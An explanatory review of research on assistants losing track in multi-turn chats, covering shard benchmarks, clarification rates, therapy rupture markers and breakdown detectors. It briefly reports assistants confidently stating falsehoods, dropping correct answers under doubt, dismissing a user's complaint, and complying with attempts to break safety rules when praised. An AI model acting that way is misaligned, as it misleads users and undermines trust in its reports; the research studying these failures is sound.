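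In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the shard benchmark on five models, then replayed 2,973 of the conversations with every earlier assistant reply replaced by "Acknowledged". The user's messages stayed the same, and the model wrote a new final answer. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Receiving the instruction in pieces had lowered these models' scores by about 0.186 on average, so replacing their replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

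That average is small, but the effects on individual tasks were large and went in both directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on software calls and fell by 0.133 on Python. In the pass-or-fail tasks, replacing the earlier replies turned 51% of the failed conversations into successes and 15% of the successful ones into failures. Simply rerunning the model would have fixed some of the failed conversations too, but in a smaller test on one model, replacing the replies worked better than rerunning. Earlier replies evidently contain both mistakes that mislead the model and work that it needs.

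Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 64% of the conversations at least one improved the result. Replacing an early reply was only slightly more likely to help than replacing a late one, so a mistake made mid-conversation can apparently persist too.

Several narrower experiments found a similar tendency to stick to earlier output. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small coding models that saw their own failed program produced a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that wrong answers in the transcript made models repeat those answers and vary their responses less. This tendency can also be useful. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) found that leaving an earlier answer in view made models less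 likely to abandon a right answer after bad advice, though it also made them less likely to correct a wrong one after good advice.

### Whether the model or the exchange is at fault

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that in long conversations, models' understanding of what the user wants collapses while their ability to carry out tasks stays intact. Success requires both, so a model that understands 60% of its tasks and can do 95% of those will succeed about 57% of the time. They attribute the collapse to the model falling back on what an average user would mean. On this view, a larger model would only get better at guessing what the average user wants.

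They also argue that models mistake a fragmentary follow-up for approval of the last answer. This fits the snowball problem well. If the assistant answers "three hours", the simulated user usually just adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. It rarely says the answer was wrong, so the assistant may treat the new fact as a detail to add to an accepted solution.

The argument about missing information is weaker, because the user has revealed everything by the last turn, and models do well when they get the same pieces of information in a list. Liu and colleagues' own remedy adds a second model that rewrites the user's scattered messages as one complete instruction, which it could not do reliably if details were still missing.

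Because the simulated user is passive, it is hard to apply the 39% figure to real conversations. Laban and colleagues think they have probably underestimated the problem, because real users misunderstand terms and give up in frustration. But real users also object, as many did in Shao and colleagues' data, so the figure could be too high or too low.

### Which remedies helped

Laban and colleagues tried several remedies on GPT-4o, using the Python, database, software-call and arithmetic tasks.

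| What GPT-4o received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The whole instruction | 93.0 |
| All shards in one bulleted list | 90.9 |
| One shard per turn | 59.1 |
| One shard per turn, with a warning that details may be missing | 60.2 |
| One new shard per turn, with all earlier shards repeated | 65.3 |
| One shard per turn, with everything restated at the end | 76.6 |

GPT-4o gained only about one point from the warning, even though the warning also gave it the option to ask for clarification. Repeating the earlier shards at every turn recovered a little under a fifth of the loss. Restating everything at the end recovered about half, but a real user does not know which turn will be the last.

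Lowering the temperature, which controls the randomness in word choice, did not help much either. Setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when the model received the whole instruction at once, but only from 41.0 to 29.7 when it received one shard per turn, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Some variation remains at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

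Two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated about as much as the others. Reasoning models wrote replies that were 33% longer on average, which leaves more room for assumptions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), however, found that on long tasks, models' past errors made new ones more likely, but Qwen3 models no longer showed this effect when they reasoned first. Reasoning may help a model recompute a step it got wrong without helping it notice that it has misread the user.

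The most promising remedy is to start a new chat. Laban and colleagues advise users to first ask the assistant to collect everything they have told it into a summary, then take that summary to the new chat. Their study did not test this routine, but the high score for the bulleted list suggests that it should work if the summary is accurate. The assistant may copy its misreading into the summary, so the shop owner would have to check that it says "numbered pages" and does not mention scrolling. Such workarounds may eventually become unnecessary, since *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training can largely close the gap.

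### How much of the effect remains

Laban's team has since tested models from GPT-5 onwards. The accuracy drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's February 2026 news report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

Li and colleagues measured smaller losses, of 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Much of the improvement over the original study comes from differences in method, since the older GPT-4o lost 19.3 points in their test but its scores in the original study imply a loss of about 28. A fairer comparison uses only Li and colleagues' results, in which GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30% less than GPT-4o.

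Declines also appear outside this benchmark. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a decline on questions that require combining several facts, and letting the model look up documents did not remove it. On real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of assistants that use software tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. The last two results are weaker evidence that early misreadings persist, because follow-up questions may simply be harder, and the automatic judge in *ToolTurns* has no access to what the assistant's tools returned for earlier requests.

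The effect has therefore shrunk but not disappeared, at least in the models these researchers tested. All of those models are older than the strongest models of December 2026.

### How rarely assistants check

An assistant could catch a bad guess by checking it with the user. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for such checks in logs from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Assistants clarified in 2% of their turns and users in 6% of theirs. Users also made 15.6 times as many follow-up requests as assistants did. In 45% of their turns, assistants supplied more than the user had reasonably asked for. This is another way to cover several possible readings, but it gives the user more to read.

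The researchers compared these logs with conversations in which a person plays the assistant. The human assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so a low rate isn't necessarily a fault. But users had to correct misunderstandings much more often with a language model, in 18% of turns compared with 3% with a human assistant. Some of that gap may be due to the tasks, since the human assistants mostly handled travel and restaurant enquiries with fairly clear requirements.

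Early trouble also predicted later trouble. On WildChat, a user's first message had a 12% chance of being an attempt to fix a misunderstanding. After one such attempt, the chance that the next message was another rose to 30%. On Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. Difficult requests could produce this pattern even if no misreading persisted, because they cause trouble at every turn. Among people with several WildChat sessions, 10.7% of sessions also began with the user rewording or correcting a request from the previous half hour. Shao and colleagues' figures leave out these restarts.

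Shaikh and colleagues then built RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. The right response to each is to ask for clarification, offer a follow-up question or just answer. Models including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% when one was. Their overall accuracy was 23%, below the 33% expected from choosing at random.

The answer key is debatable because it relies on how users responded to an older assistant. It labels "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, but many people who ask that would rather have a list of common causes than a question. The near-total absence of clarifying questions is harder to dismiss, since other requests in the test are pasted code with no instruction.

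### Corrections that do not last

The assistant may carry on as before even when the user asks a question or makes a correction. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 40 people solved puzzles with GPT-4.1 by text chat. The helper saw a target pattern of four pieces, and the worker had to pick those pieces out of 24, many of them similar, and put them in the right places. GPT-4.1 played the helper with half of the participants and the worker with the other half. In half of the pairs, the helper could also see the worker's progress.

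Pairs solved more puzzles when the helper could see the work. When the helper could not see it, the partners clarified and repaired less often, and each mostly accepted what the other had written. People in earlier studies checked with each other more often in this situation, and these pairs should have needed to as well.

In one of these conversations, GPT-4.1 told a person where to put a piece, and the person asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece. The question was a chance to catch any mistake before adding another piece, and GPT-4.1 could have used it by asking the person to describe the board.

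In another conversation, a person asked GPT-4.1 to place a cream piece with horizontal lines and then rotate it 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, GPT-4.1 placed the same piece unrotated, and the person had to repeat the instruction. The researchers present this as a failure to remember a repair. That may be too harsh, because the pattern changed between puzzles and the rotation might have applied only to the first. But pairs did not become more accurate over the four puzzles, even though the same pieces kept appearing.

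Poelitz and colleagues write that GPT-4.1 often failed to clarify or update its assumptions, but they base this on reading the chat logs and give no rate for either failure. They caution that other models, prompts or interfaces might produce different results. In their logs, people adapted to the model more than it adapted to them. Some adopted the ID numbers GPT-4.1 used for the pieces, and one wrote "put ID0 on 0,0". GPT-4.1 kept repeating full descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" long after "the checkerboard" would have been enough.

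## Signs of strain that therapists look for

Some people who solved puzzles with GPT-4.1 adopted its ID numbers for the pieces without comment. They may have found the numbers convenient or given up on being understood, and it is hard to tell which from a chat log. Psychotherapy researchers face the same difficulty with patients who agree to everything, and have developed ways to recognise strain that nobody mentions.

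*Rupture Resolution Rating System (3RS)* (Eubanks, Muran and Safran, 2015) lists 14 markers for observers, which are things a patient says or does that suggest a rupture. In seven, the patient withdraws from the therapist or the work of therapy, and in the other seven the patient confronts the therapist or resists the work. According to *The Science of the Therapist Under Pressure* (Muran and Eubanks, 2020), a patient who withdraws sacrifices something they want in order to keep the relationship, while one who confronts risks the relationship to defend what they want.

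The 3RS measures a lack of collaboration, which is different from disagreement. A patient who says "no, I think it's more about my girlfriend than my job" is disagreeing with the therapist but helping to find the cause. Patients can also withdraw while appearing to agree, for example by praising a homework exercise they secretly think is useless.

### The fourteen markers

The last column imagines what the shop owner might type after the coding agent has delivered a second wrong version of the order list.

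| Withdrawal marker | What the patient does | What the shop owner might type |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Denies a feeling that is plain to see | "I'm not annoyed, it's fine" |
| Minimal response | Goes silent or answers as briefly as possible | "ok" |
| Abstract communication | Hides behind vague or intellectual language | "I suppose every tool has its own idea of a page" |
| Avoidant storytelling or shifting topic | Tells a story or changes the subject to avoid the work | "Funny, our last web designer had an odd system for invoices" |
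| Deference | Agrees too readily, or flatters | "You know best, whatever you think is right" |
| Content/affect split | Shows a feeling that doesn't match the words | "That's the third time it's lost my filters, haha :)" |
| Self-criticism or hopelessness | Sinks into self-blame that shuts the therapist out | "I'm useless at explaining this, there's no point" |

| Confrontation marker | What the patient does | What the shop owner might type |
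|---|---|---|
| Complaint about the therapist | Criticises the therapist's manner or competence | "You never read what I write" |
| Rejecting an intervention | Dismisses a question, idea or offer of support | "Who cares how many orders there are? That's irrelevant" |
| Complaint about activities | Objects to a task | "I don't see why I should write a spec for one page" |
| Complaint about parameters | Objects to the schedule or other terms | "I can't work with this message limit" |
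| Complaint about progress | Doubts that anything has improved | "We've been at this for an hour and it's no better" |
| Defending oneself | Answers a criticism, real or imagined | "My instructions were perfectly clear" |
| Efforts to control | Gives orders or demands a quick fix | "Stop explaining and just fix it" |

Observers can never tell from the wording alone whether a marker is present. Eubanks and her co-authors give the example of a patient who compliments a female therapist's skirt. From a grandmotherly patient this is probably friendly, but from a domineering man who often makes sexual remarks about his female employees it would count as an effort to control. Some patients always talk intellectually, and observers should ignore that unless it interferes with the work of therapy.

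The 3RS also distinguishes hostile complaints about the therapist, such as "You could have stopped me!", from healthy self-assertion, such as calmly admitting to getting lost in stories and asking the therapist to step in next time. By that standard, much of the pushback in the SWE-chat logs would not be a rupture. For example, a developer who points out that the agent has overlooked a field in the data is collaborating with it.

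### How observers code a session

Observers watch a video of the session in five-minute segments. They tick each marker they see and use a separate mark for doubtful cases. One sentence can get two ticks, for instance if a patient complains about both the homework and the therapist's nagging. Eubanks and colleagues warn that beginners tend to find too many ruptures, and advise them to "wait and watch" when in doubt. They also tell observers to notice their own boredom, which may mean the patient is avoiding anything that matters.

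After the session, the observers rate from 1 to 5 how much each kind of marker affected the alliance. They do this separately from counting the markers, because one serious rupture can do more harm than many small ones. They also rate how much the therapist caused or worsened the ruptures, and they code the therapist's attempts to repair them.

Scoring a session in five-minute segments is a compromise. A single score for the whole session hides the changes within it, while a single speaking turn often contains too little to show whether a rupture is happening. Software that labels a user's messages one at a time has the same lack of context. For example, it may be impossible to classify "Fine" until the next two messages arrive.

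A 2022 revision reduced the withdrawal markers to three groups (masking one's experience, avoiding the work and shutting down) and extended the coding to the therapist. Cirasola, Szegedi and colleagues (2024) used it in *You can't really have a relationship with them* to code the seven sessions that a depressed teenager attended before dropping out. The teenager scored highest on masking, which includes deference and cheerfulness that does not fit the subject. The therapist also showed signs of masking, though milder ones.

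#### How well observers agree

Researchers score agreement between observers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. *Withdrawal ruptures in adolescents with borderline personality disorder psychotherapy* (2023) cites scores of 0.85 to 0.98 for the 3RS.

Agreement can be much lower when observers have to say exactly when a rupture happened. Luo, Hopwood and colleagues (2021), in *Using Interpersonal Dimensions of Personality and Personality Pathology*, cut the segments to 30 seconds and applied the 3RS to the Gloria films, in which one patient has a session with each of three therapists. Their four trained observers agreed fairly well on confrontation (0.73 to 0.82) but much less on withdrawal (0.40 to 0.64). *A topological data analysis method for revealing dynamic changes in psychotherapy microprocesses* (2026) also used 30-second segments and reports agreement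 of 0.60 for confrontation and 0.50 for withdrawal.

Raters sometimes agree more about withdrawal than about confrontation. In *Pattern formation, ruptures, and repairs in treatments of personality disorders* (2025), two raters reached agreement of 0.84 on withdrawal and 0.69 on confrontation. They had trained for about 50 hours and met every week to settle on joint ratings. The student coders in *Interpersonal Problems and Their Impact on Alliance Ruptures in Psychotherapy* (Iovoli, Baranowski and colleagues, 2025) had nine hours of training and reached 0.72 on the simpler question of whether a segment contained a rupture at all. The studies used different statistics, so small differences between them mean little. Even trained people watching video sometimes disagree about withdrawal, and their disagreement will carry over to software trained on their labels.

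The Gloria films suggest that ruptures depend on the pairing of therapist and patient as well as on the patient. Confrontation markers appeared in 25% of the half-minute segments in Gloria's session with Carl Rogers, 28% with Albert Ellis, and 79% with Fritz Perls.

### Inferring ruptures from ratings

Coding video is slow, so many researchers infer ruptures from questionnaires instead. Patients rate the alliance after each session, and a sudden drop counts as a rupture. The hard part is deciding how large the drop has to be. *Confessions of a New York rupture researcher* (Muran, 2019) lists several rules researchers have used, including any drop since the last session, a drop of at least one point, and a rating well below the patient's own average.

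These rules can give different results for the same patient. Suppose a patient rates six sessions 5.8, 6.0, 5.8, 6.1, 5.3 and 6.0 out of 7. The first rule identifies ruptures in the third and fifth sessions. The second identifies none, because the largest drop is 0.8. The third identifies one in the fifth session, if the limit is set at 1.5 standard deviations below the patient's average.

*Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these indirect measures from direct ones, such as the 3RS or a questionnaire with explicit questions about tension or misunderstanding. According to the comparisons it cites, drops in ratings can miss withdrawal, as well as ruptures that therapist and patient repair within the session, before the patient fills in the form. Strain present from the first session may not produce a drop either.

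Patients can rate the alliance highly even when their therapists notice ruptures. *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* (2019) describes a patient called L. who gave the alliance almost perfect scores after the third session and never reported a rupture. His therapist reported one in each of the first three sessions, and wrote after the second that he had gone off on tangents and she had not kept him on task. Muran asks whether patients' ratings measure the alliance or merely compliance, because an earlier study of his found better early ratings among patients whose problems with other people came from being too friendly and submissive. Developers who judge an assistant by its thumbs-up ratings should ask the same question, since the users who object least may also rate most generously.

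### How often each side notices

| Who reports | What they report | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Tension or conflict in the first six sessions | 33% to 37% of patients |
| Therapists | The same, in the same study | About 50% of therapists |
| Patients, across eight studies | Tension, or a drop in their ratings | 25% to 68% of cases |
| Observers using the 3RS | Withdrawal; confrontation | 100%; 91% of sessions |
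| Observers using another coding system | Withdrawal; confrontation | 100%; 43% of sessions |

The first row has a range because Muran and Eubanks give around 33% for a study of 128 patients, while Muran's earlier review gives 37% for the same study. The other figures also come from these two reviews.

The gap between the rates for patients and observers is larger than it looks because the two rates use different units. The first row counts every patient who reported tension in at least one of the six sessions. Even if all of these patients had reported it in all six, patients would have reported tension in no more than 37% of sessions. Observers found withdrawal in every session, in small samples of other patients.

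Part of the gap exists because the 3RS counts minor strains that may never trouble either person. A marker that appears in every session can't distinguish good sessions from bad ones, so ratings of a marker's significance are more informative than its presence. Observers also don't always find ruptures in every session. Schenk, Fürer and colleagues (2020), in *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders*, report that observers who coded the complete treatments of ten adolescents with borderline personality disorder found at least one rupture in 72% of sessions.

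Observers can see strain in a patient's behaviour that the patient hasn't reported and the therapist has overlooked. Muran and Eubanks cite a study of cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety in which observers and therapists both rated how much patients resisted. The observers' ratings were the better guide to how patients saw the alliance and whether they did their homework. Therapists may miss signs of strain because they are under pressure and absorbed in their own performance, and patients are often reluctant to mention negative feelings. If the same is true of assistants, counts of users' complaints will leave out some of the strain, and a separate model reading the log may detect signs that the assistant did not respond to.

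### What a typed conversation leaves out

These agreement figures all come from recorded therapy, so they can't show how well the markers would work in chat. Eubanks and colleagues say that observers may use transcripts alongside video but not instead of it. In one of the Gloria films, for example, Gloria tells Rogers that she is nervous but feels more comfortable because he speaks in a low voice. The transcript reads like a frank admission to someone she is beginning to trust, but on film she smiles as she says it, and the observers coded withdrawal. Over the whole session, she was friendlier in the segments where they saw more withdrawal.

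Silence is also lost in typed chat. *Withdrawal ruptures in adolescents with borderline personality disorder psychotherapy* found that pauses in speech increase during withdrawal, and raised the question of whether software could use them to detect minimal responses. Høgenhaug, Kongerslev and Kjaersdam Telléus (2024), in *The role of interpersonal coordination dynamics in alliance rupture and repair processes*, reviewed 17 studies and found that movement, heart rate and voice can all mark ruptures. They hope these signals will lead to faster, automatic methods. None of this would help a program that has only typed words and their arrival times. A four-second pause is meaningful between two people in a room, but a ten-minute gap in a chat may only mean that the shop owner was serving a customer.

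#### Markers that probably survive

Complaints about the assistant, the task or the lack of progress should carry over best from therapy, because the user puts them into words. They may even be plainer than in therapy, since a user has less reason to be tactful with an assistant. Most patients find it very hard to criticise a therapist directly, so observers using the 3RS are told to code even a hint of negative feeling. Defensiveness should also carry over. When a user insists that the instructions were perfectly clear, the assistant learns that they disagree about what caused the mistake.

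Hopelessness is the most promising of the withdrawal markers. "Never mind, I'll do it myself" is hard to misread, and it resembles the cases in Tang and colleagues' logs where the developer took over the work. But by then it may be too late for the assistant to help.

#### Markers that mean something else

The 3RS treats a patient's efforts to control the therapist as a sign of strain, but similar behavior toward an AI assistant usually isn't one. One of its examples is a patient who demands "none of that fancy therapist talk; I want a direct answer", which would be an ordinary style instruction to an assistant. Users normally tell assistants what to do, so an order is a sign of strain only when something else changes with it, such as the user repeating it for the third time. A complaint about parameters, such as a message limit, is real friction, but it doesn't mean that the user and the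 assistant misunderstand each other.

Vague language is also weak evidence of strain. A patient may use it to keep the therapist at a distance, but a user who wants the page to "feel cleaner" usually hasn't worked out the details. Changing the subject is weak evidence too, since users often move on because the last problem is solved. Ignoring a request from the assistant is a stronger sign. If the agent asks the owner to test page 7 and the owner replies with a question about invoices, the agent still has no confirmation that page 7 works. Raters using the 3RS treat undone homework similarly, nearly always coding it as a complaint about the activity.

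The mismatch between words and feeling is almost invisible in text, apart from the occasional "haha" or smiley. Denial is also hard to spot, because the assistant cannot see the feeling that the user denies. Sometimes the user's actions reveal it, as when an owner types "it's fine" and then undoes the agent's change.

#### Short replies and easy agreement

"Ok" is the most ambiguous marker, because many people type that way when they are content. The rule about patients who always talk intellectually suggests comparing each message with how that user usually writes. If the shop owner has been writing three sentences at a time and suddenly sends only "ok", the change is more informative than the word itself. The change is still weak evidence, since the owner may have switched to a phone or received a question that needed only one word. An assistant with no memory of earlier sessions also has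 little to compare with when a user is terse from the start.

Deference also means something different with an assistant. A patient who gives in to a therapist hides what they need to protect a relationship with someone they will see again next week. A user risks almost nothing by contradicting an assistant, so this kind of appeasement should be less common. But a user also risks little by falsely saying "looks good", because they can close the window and throw the code away. The shop owner may also defer because they can't read the code and assume the agent is right. In that case there is no quarrel to detect, but the misreading stays in the shop's software.

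The assistant's side of the conversation is easier to examine, since the log contains everything it wrote to the user. Muran and Eubanks apply the markers to therapists, who may withdraw by becoming passive or confront by criticising the patient. An assistant behaves deferentially when it gives up a correct answer as soon as the user doubts it, whatever is going on inside the model. By contrast, the meme page developer's agent dismissed the developer's complaint by saying that page links were unnecessary.

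## Detecting a breakdown from the conversation

A detector is a program that monitors a live chat for breakdowns. It has only the log and must reach a verdict within seconds, whereas the observers who code therapy sessions have video, training and as much time as they need. The detector bases its verdict on certain signals and follows a rule for when that verdict may raise an alarm. The rule matters as much as the verdict, because a detector that catches every breakdown doesn't help the shop owner if it also interrupts whenever the work is going well.

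### Checking a reply before the user sees it

Much of the early research used data from the Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge, a contest for programs that spot bad chatbot replies. For its fifth edition, in 2020, between 15 and 30 people marked each reply as a breakdown, a possible breakdown or neither, according to *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (Ghassel, Li and Zhu, 2025). In a typical breakdown, a chatbot says it is nice to go shopping alone and, two replies later, that it is fun to go shopping with somebody. The contest's idea of a breakdown is narrower than a collaboration breakdown. "Pagination is in place" is a coherent reply, so the contest's annotators would have had no reason to mark it.

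Ghassel and his co-authors trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the contest data and used it to monitor a larger assistant. The monitor receives the conversation so far and the reply the assistant is about to send. It produces a yes-or-no verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a written justification. If the verdict is "no breakdown", or the confidence is below a set threshold, the reply goes to the user. Otherwise a still larger model writes a new reply, and the monitor checks that one too. Ghassel and his co-authors report that this arrangement cuts running costs by 54%, because the expensive model runs only when the monitor rejects a reply. They also found that models reached more careful verdicts when they wrote the justification first. Models that gave the verdict first tended to justify it with too much confidence.

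The monitor classified 81.5% of the English contest replies correctly, compared with 73.2% for the same model before training. Its accuracy was only 67.2% on BETOLD, a collection of phone calls to a booking service in which a call counts as a failure if the caller gives up partway or asks for a human. About a third of the calls fail, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been about as accurate. Judging by its other scores, the monitor caught roughly three quarters of the failed calls, but about half of its alarms were false.

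Checking a reply before the assistant sends it can stop a bad reply from reaching the user. But this check cannot use the user's reaction, which is often the first evidence that the user and the assistant meant different things.

### Signals in what the user does next

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) searched 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant for six signs of dissatisfaction. Simple rules picked out candidates, and a language model then checked them.

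| Signal | What the software looks for | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | A message nearly identical to the last request | 10,337 |
| Rephrase | The last request in slightly different words | 4,773 |
| Skim | A new message too soon for the user to have read the reply | 756 |
| Complain | Set phrases of complaint | 199 |
| Dismiss | Set phrases that brush the reply aside | 187 |
| Dislike | A click on the dislike button | 65 |

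Repeats and rephrasings make up 93% of these signals and outnumber complaints, dismissals and dislikes combined by more than 30 to 1. A company that counted only dislikes would find 65 of the 16,317 signals. Unlike clicking the dislike button, asking again might help the user complete the task.

Such signals can be crude. The rule for skimming applies when the next message arrives within 30 seconds and within 0.15 seconds per character of the reply, so a 100-character reply counts as skimmed if the user responds within 15 seconds. The rule correctly flags a user who responds quickly after seeing in the first line that the assistant has taken "NK" for North Korea, but it also flags a user who only needed the first line. Similar wording is ambiguous too, since a user who asks about trains to Paris and then about trains to Rome repeats nearly everything without being dissatisfied. The language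 model that checks the candidates has to distinguish these cases.

Users can also be dissatisfied when collaboration hasn't broken down. Verbosity is the most common fault among the bad replies in UXBench, and a user can find a reply too long while agreeing with the assistant about everything else.

#### Tool errors

Agents leave more evidence of a breakdown than chatbots. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a detector that reads the full record of an agent's run, including its written reasoning, the documents it looked up, and whether each tool call succeeded. The detector looks for corrections, repetition, negative wording and abandonment. It passes a session on for diagnosis if its confidence is high enough or the record contains an explicit signal such as a tool error.

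Tool errors are easy to find but weak evidence of a breakdown. A coding agent routinely runs a test, sees it fail and fixes the code without having misunderstood the user. And the agent that built infinite scroll for the shop owner may not have triggered any errors, because the code did what the agent intended.

On 75 invented sessions, the detector found all 60 dissatisfied users and raised no false alarms. A bare prompt asking whether the user was dissatisfied did just as well. Zhao and colleagues conclude that modern models are good at recognising dissatisfaction, but the invented users may have expressed it more plainly than real users do. Only 15 of the sessions were free of dissatisfaction, so even a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate would have about a one-in-five chance of raising no false alarms.

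#### Tone of voice

Spoken assistants could use tone as well as words to detect a breakdown. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) tested eight models that process speech directly instead of a transcript. They used a speech synthesiser to read 353 tasks aloud in a neutral voice and in a frustrated one, then asked each model to identify the tone. When the wording was neutral, no model recognised the frustrated voice in more than 3.1% of clips. The frustration was mild, and human listeners judged short excerpts correctly only 65.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of the eight models detected strong acted anger in at least 73% of clips, so they could recognise some emotion in speech.

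Luo and her co-authors trained a simple classifier on the numbers that the two open models compute internally as they process the audio. The classifier could tell which of two clips had the frustrated voice 67% of the time in one model and 69% in the other. At the point where the models begin to answer, its accuracy fell to 61% and 54%, and 54% is no better than chance. Both models therefore contain some information about the voice, but it largely fades before they answer. The evidence for the six closed models is only indirect. A frustrated voice made some of them more likely to report frustration when the words were frustrated too.

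A developer who relies on asking such a model how the user sounds will miss mild irritation. Reading the model's internal numbers may not be the best remedy, because 18 simple measurements of the audio also identified the frustrated clip 67% of the time.

### Why the next message is hard to interpret

Even a plain written reaction can have several meanings. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The conversations came from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. They counted a message as negative feedback if the user rephrased a request, pointed out an error or asked for something missing. This includes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", although the user may have been happy with the plot and thought of the labels only after seeing it. Another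 user combined praise with negative feedback in a single message: "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step".

Praise is no more reliable. In the LMSYS conversations, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to make the model break its safety rules, and users praised it for complying. Training an assistant to produce whatever earns praise would reinforce that compliance. When Liu and her co-authors trained models on replies rewritten to take account of users' complaints, the models improved on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

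Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, a language model, as an automatic feedback detector. On full conversations, 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback (precision), but it found only 36% of all the feedback (recall). On short excerpts that always ended in feedback, recall rose to 69%. GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, so these figures do not show the limit of what a detector can do. But the difference in recall shows how much a test on hand-picked excerpts can overstate a detector's performance on full conversations.

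These labels still depend on an outsider's reading of the message. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) instead used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The detectors had to find the user messages that came straight after such a reply, which made up 17.8% of the 824 user messages. Each detector's score was its precision, averaged over settings from the strictest to the most lenient. Random guessing would score 17.8%, and the best detector scored 33.2%. GPT-5.1, which had no training on these conversations, scored 25.9% when given only the user's message.

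A small trained model scored 32.0% when given only the assistant's reply and 33.1% when given only the user's reaction, so the reaction was hardly more informative for that model. Many dissatisfied users evidently write an ordinary next message.

A change in how the user writes can be more revealing. One detector of unusual messages improved from 20.0% to 32.8% when it also received the user's previous message. In one conversation, a user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop and then wrote only "SHORTER". The drop from a full request to a single word is a possible sign of impatience, even though the word itself is an ordinary instruction. This supports comparing each message with the user's own habits, an idea that arose from the therapy markers.

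Changes in a conversation can also mislead a detector. One user pasted in a line of code after receiving an explanation of a search function. GPT-5.1 classified the message as dissatisfied, perhaps because the topic seemed to have shifted, but the user had reported no dissatisfaction. With only about 44 dissatisfied messages in each test set, a gap of a few points between two detectors is little evidence that one is better. But the scores on these test sets are too far below the perfect score on invented sessions to be explained by chance.

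### Failures the user never mentions

All of these signals require the user to react. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) set out to count the failures after which users give no overt sign of trouble. They removed immediate refusals and conversations tagged as explicit or adversarial from WildChat, then drew a random sample of 100,000 English conversations. Users held these conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024.

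Claude Opus 4.6, which did the final labelling, found a failure in 62,557 conversations. It classed 12% of these failures as visible, meaning the user corrected the assistant, complained or asked again, and 79% as invisible. The other 9% were mixed, for example when the user corrected a factual error but missed that the assistant had also dropped a requirement.

Potts and Sudhof sort invisible failures into eight types. The examples below apply them to the shop owner's session.

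| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user leaves with the goal unmet and says nothing | The owner sees the endless list and closes the window |
| Silent mismatch | A plausible reply serves a different goal, and nobody notices | The agent builds infinite scroll and the owner thanks it |
| Confidence trap | The assistant states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it | The agent says page 7 will always show the same orders |
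| Drift | The conversation loses its connection to the original goal | The work shifts from finding old orders to loading speed |
| Death spiral | The user keeps correcting and the output hardly changes | The owner asks for page numbers three times and gets scrolling each time |
| Contradiction unravel | The assistant reverses itself without saying so | The agent puts the list at 600 orders, then at 60,000 |
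| Partial recovery | Someone spots the problem, but the fix is incomplete | Page numbers appear and the search filters disappear |
| Mystery failure | The goal goes unmet and no other type fits | The order list is still no use to the owner, for no clear reason |

Walkaways are the most common type, followed by silent mismatches and confidence traps, and each of the three occurs in more conversations than visible failure. Only ten conversations contain a mystery failure. A conversation can belong to several types. Confidence traps often occur with contradictions, so an assistant may state one thing firmly and later state the opposite just as firmly.

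Visible failures are most strongly associated with software development, and silent mismatches with creative writing. It is obvious that something is wrong when a program crashes, but a user can read a competent story without noticing that it has the wrong theme. A low complaint rate in a field may therefore mean only that users there find it hard to spot mistakes.

#### Labelling in two stages

Potts and Sudhof first had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 label the raw conversations, but the two models did not agree well enough. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.62 on whether a conversation had failed and how visibly, and 0.52 on the types.

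In the final method, three models first check each conversation for 63 specific signals, such as a user correction, a factual error or an unstated assumption. The labelling model then receives only a short report of which signals the three models found and whether they agreed. Agreement rose to 0.84 for failures and 0.81 for types.

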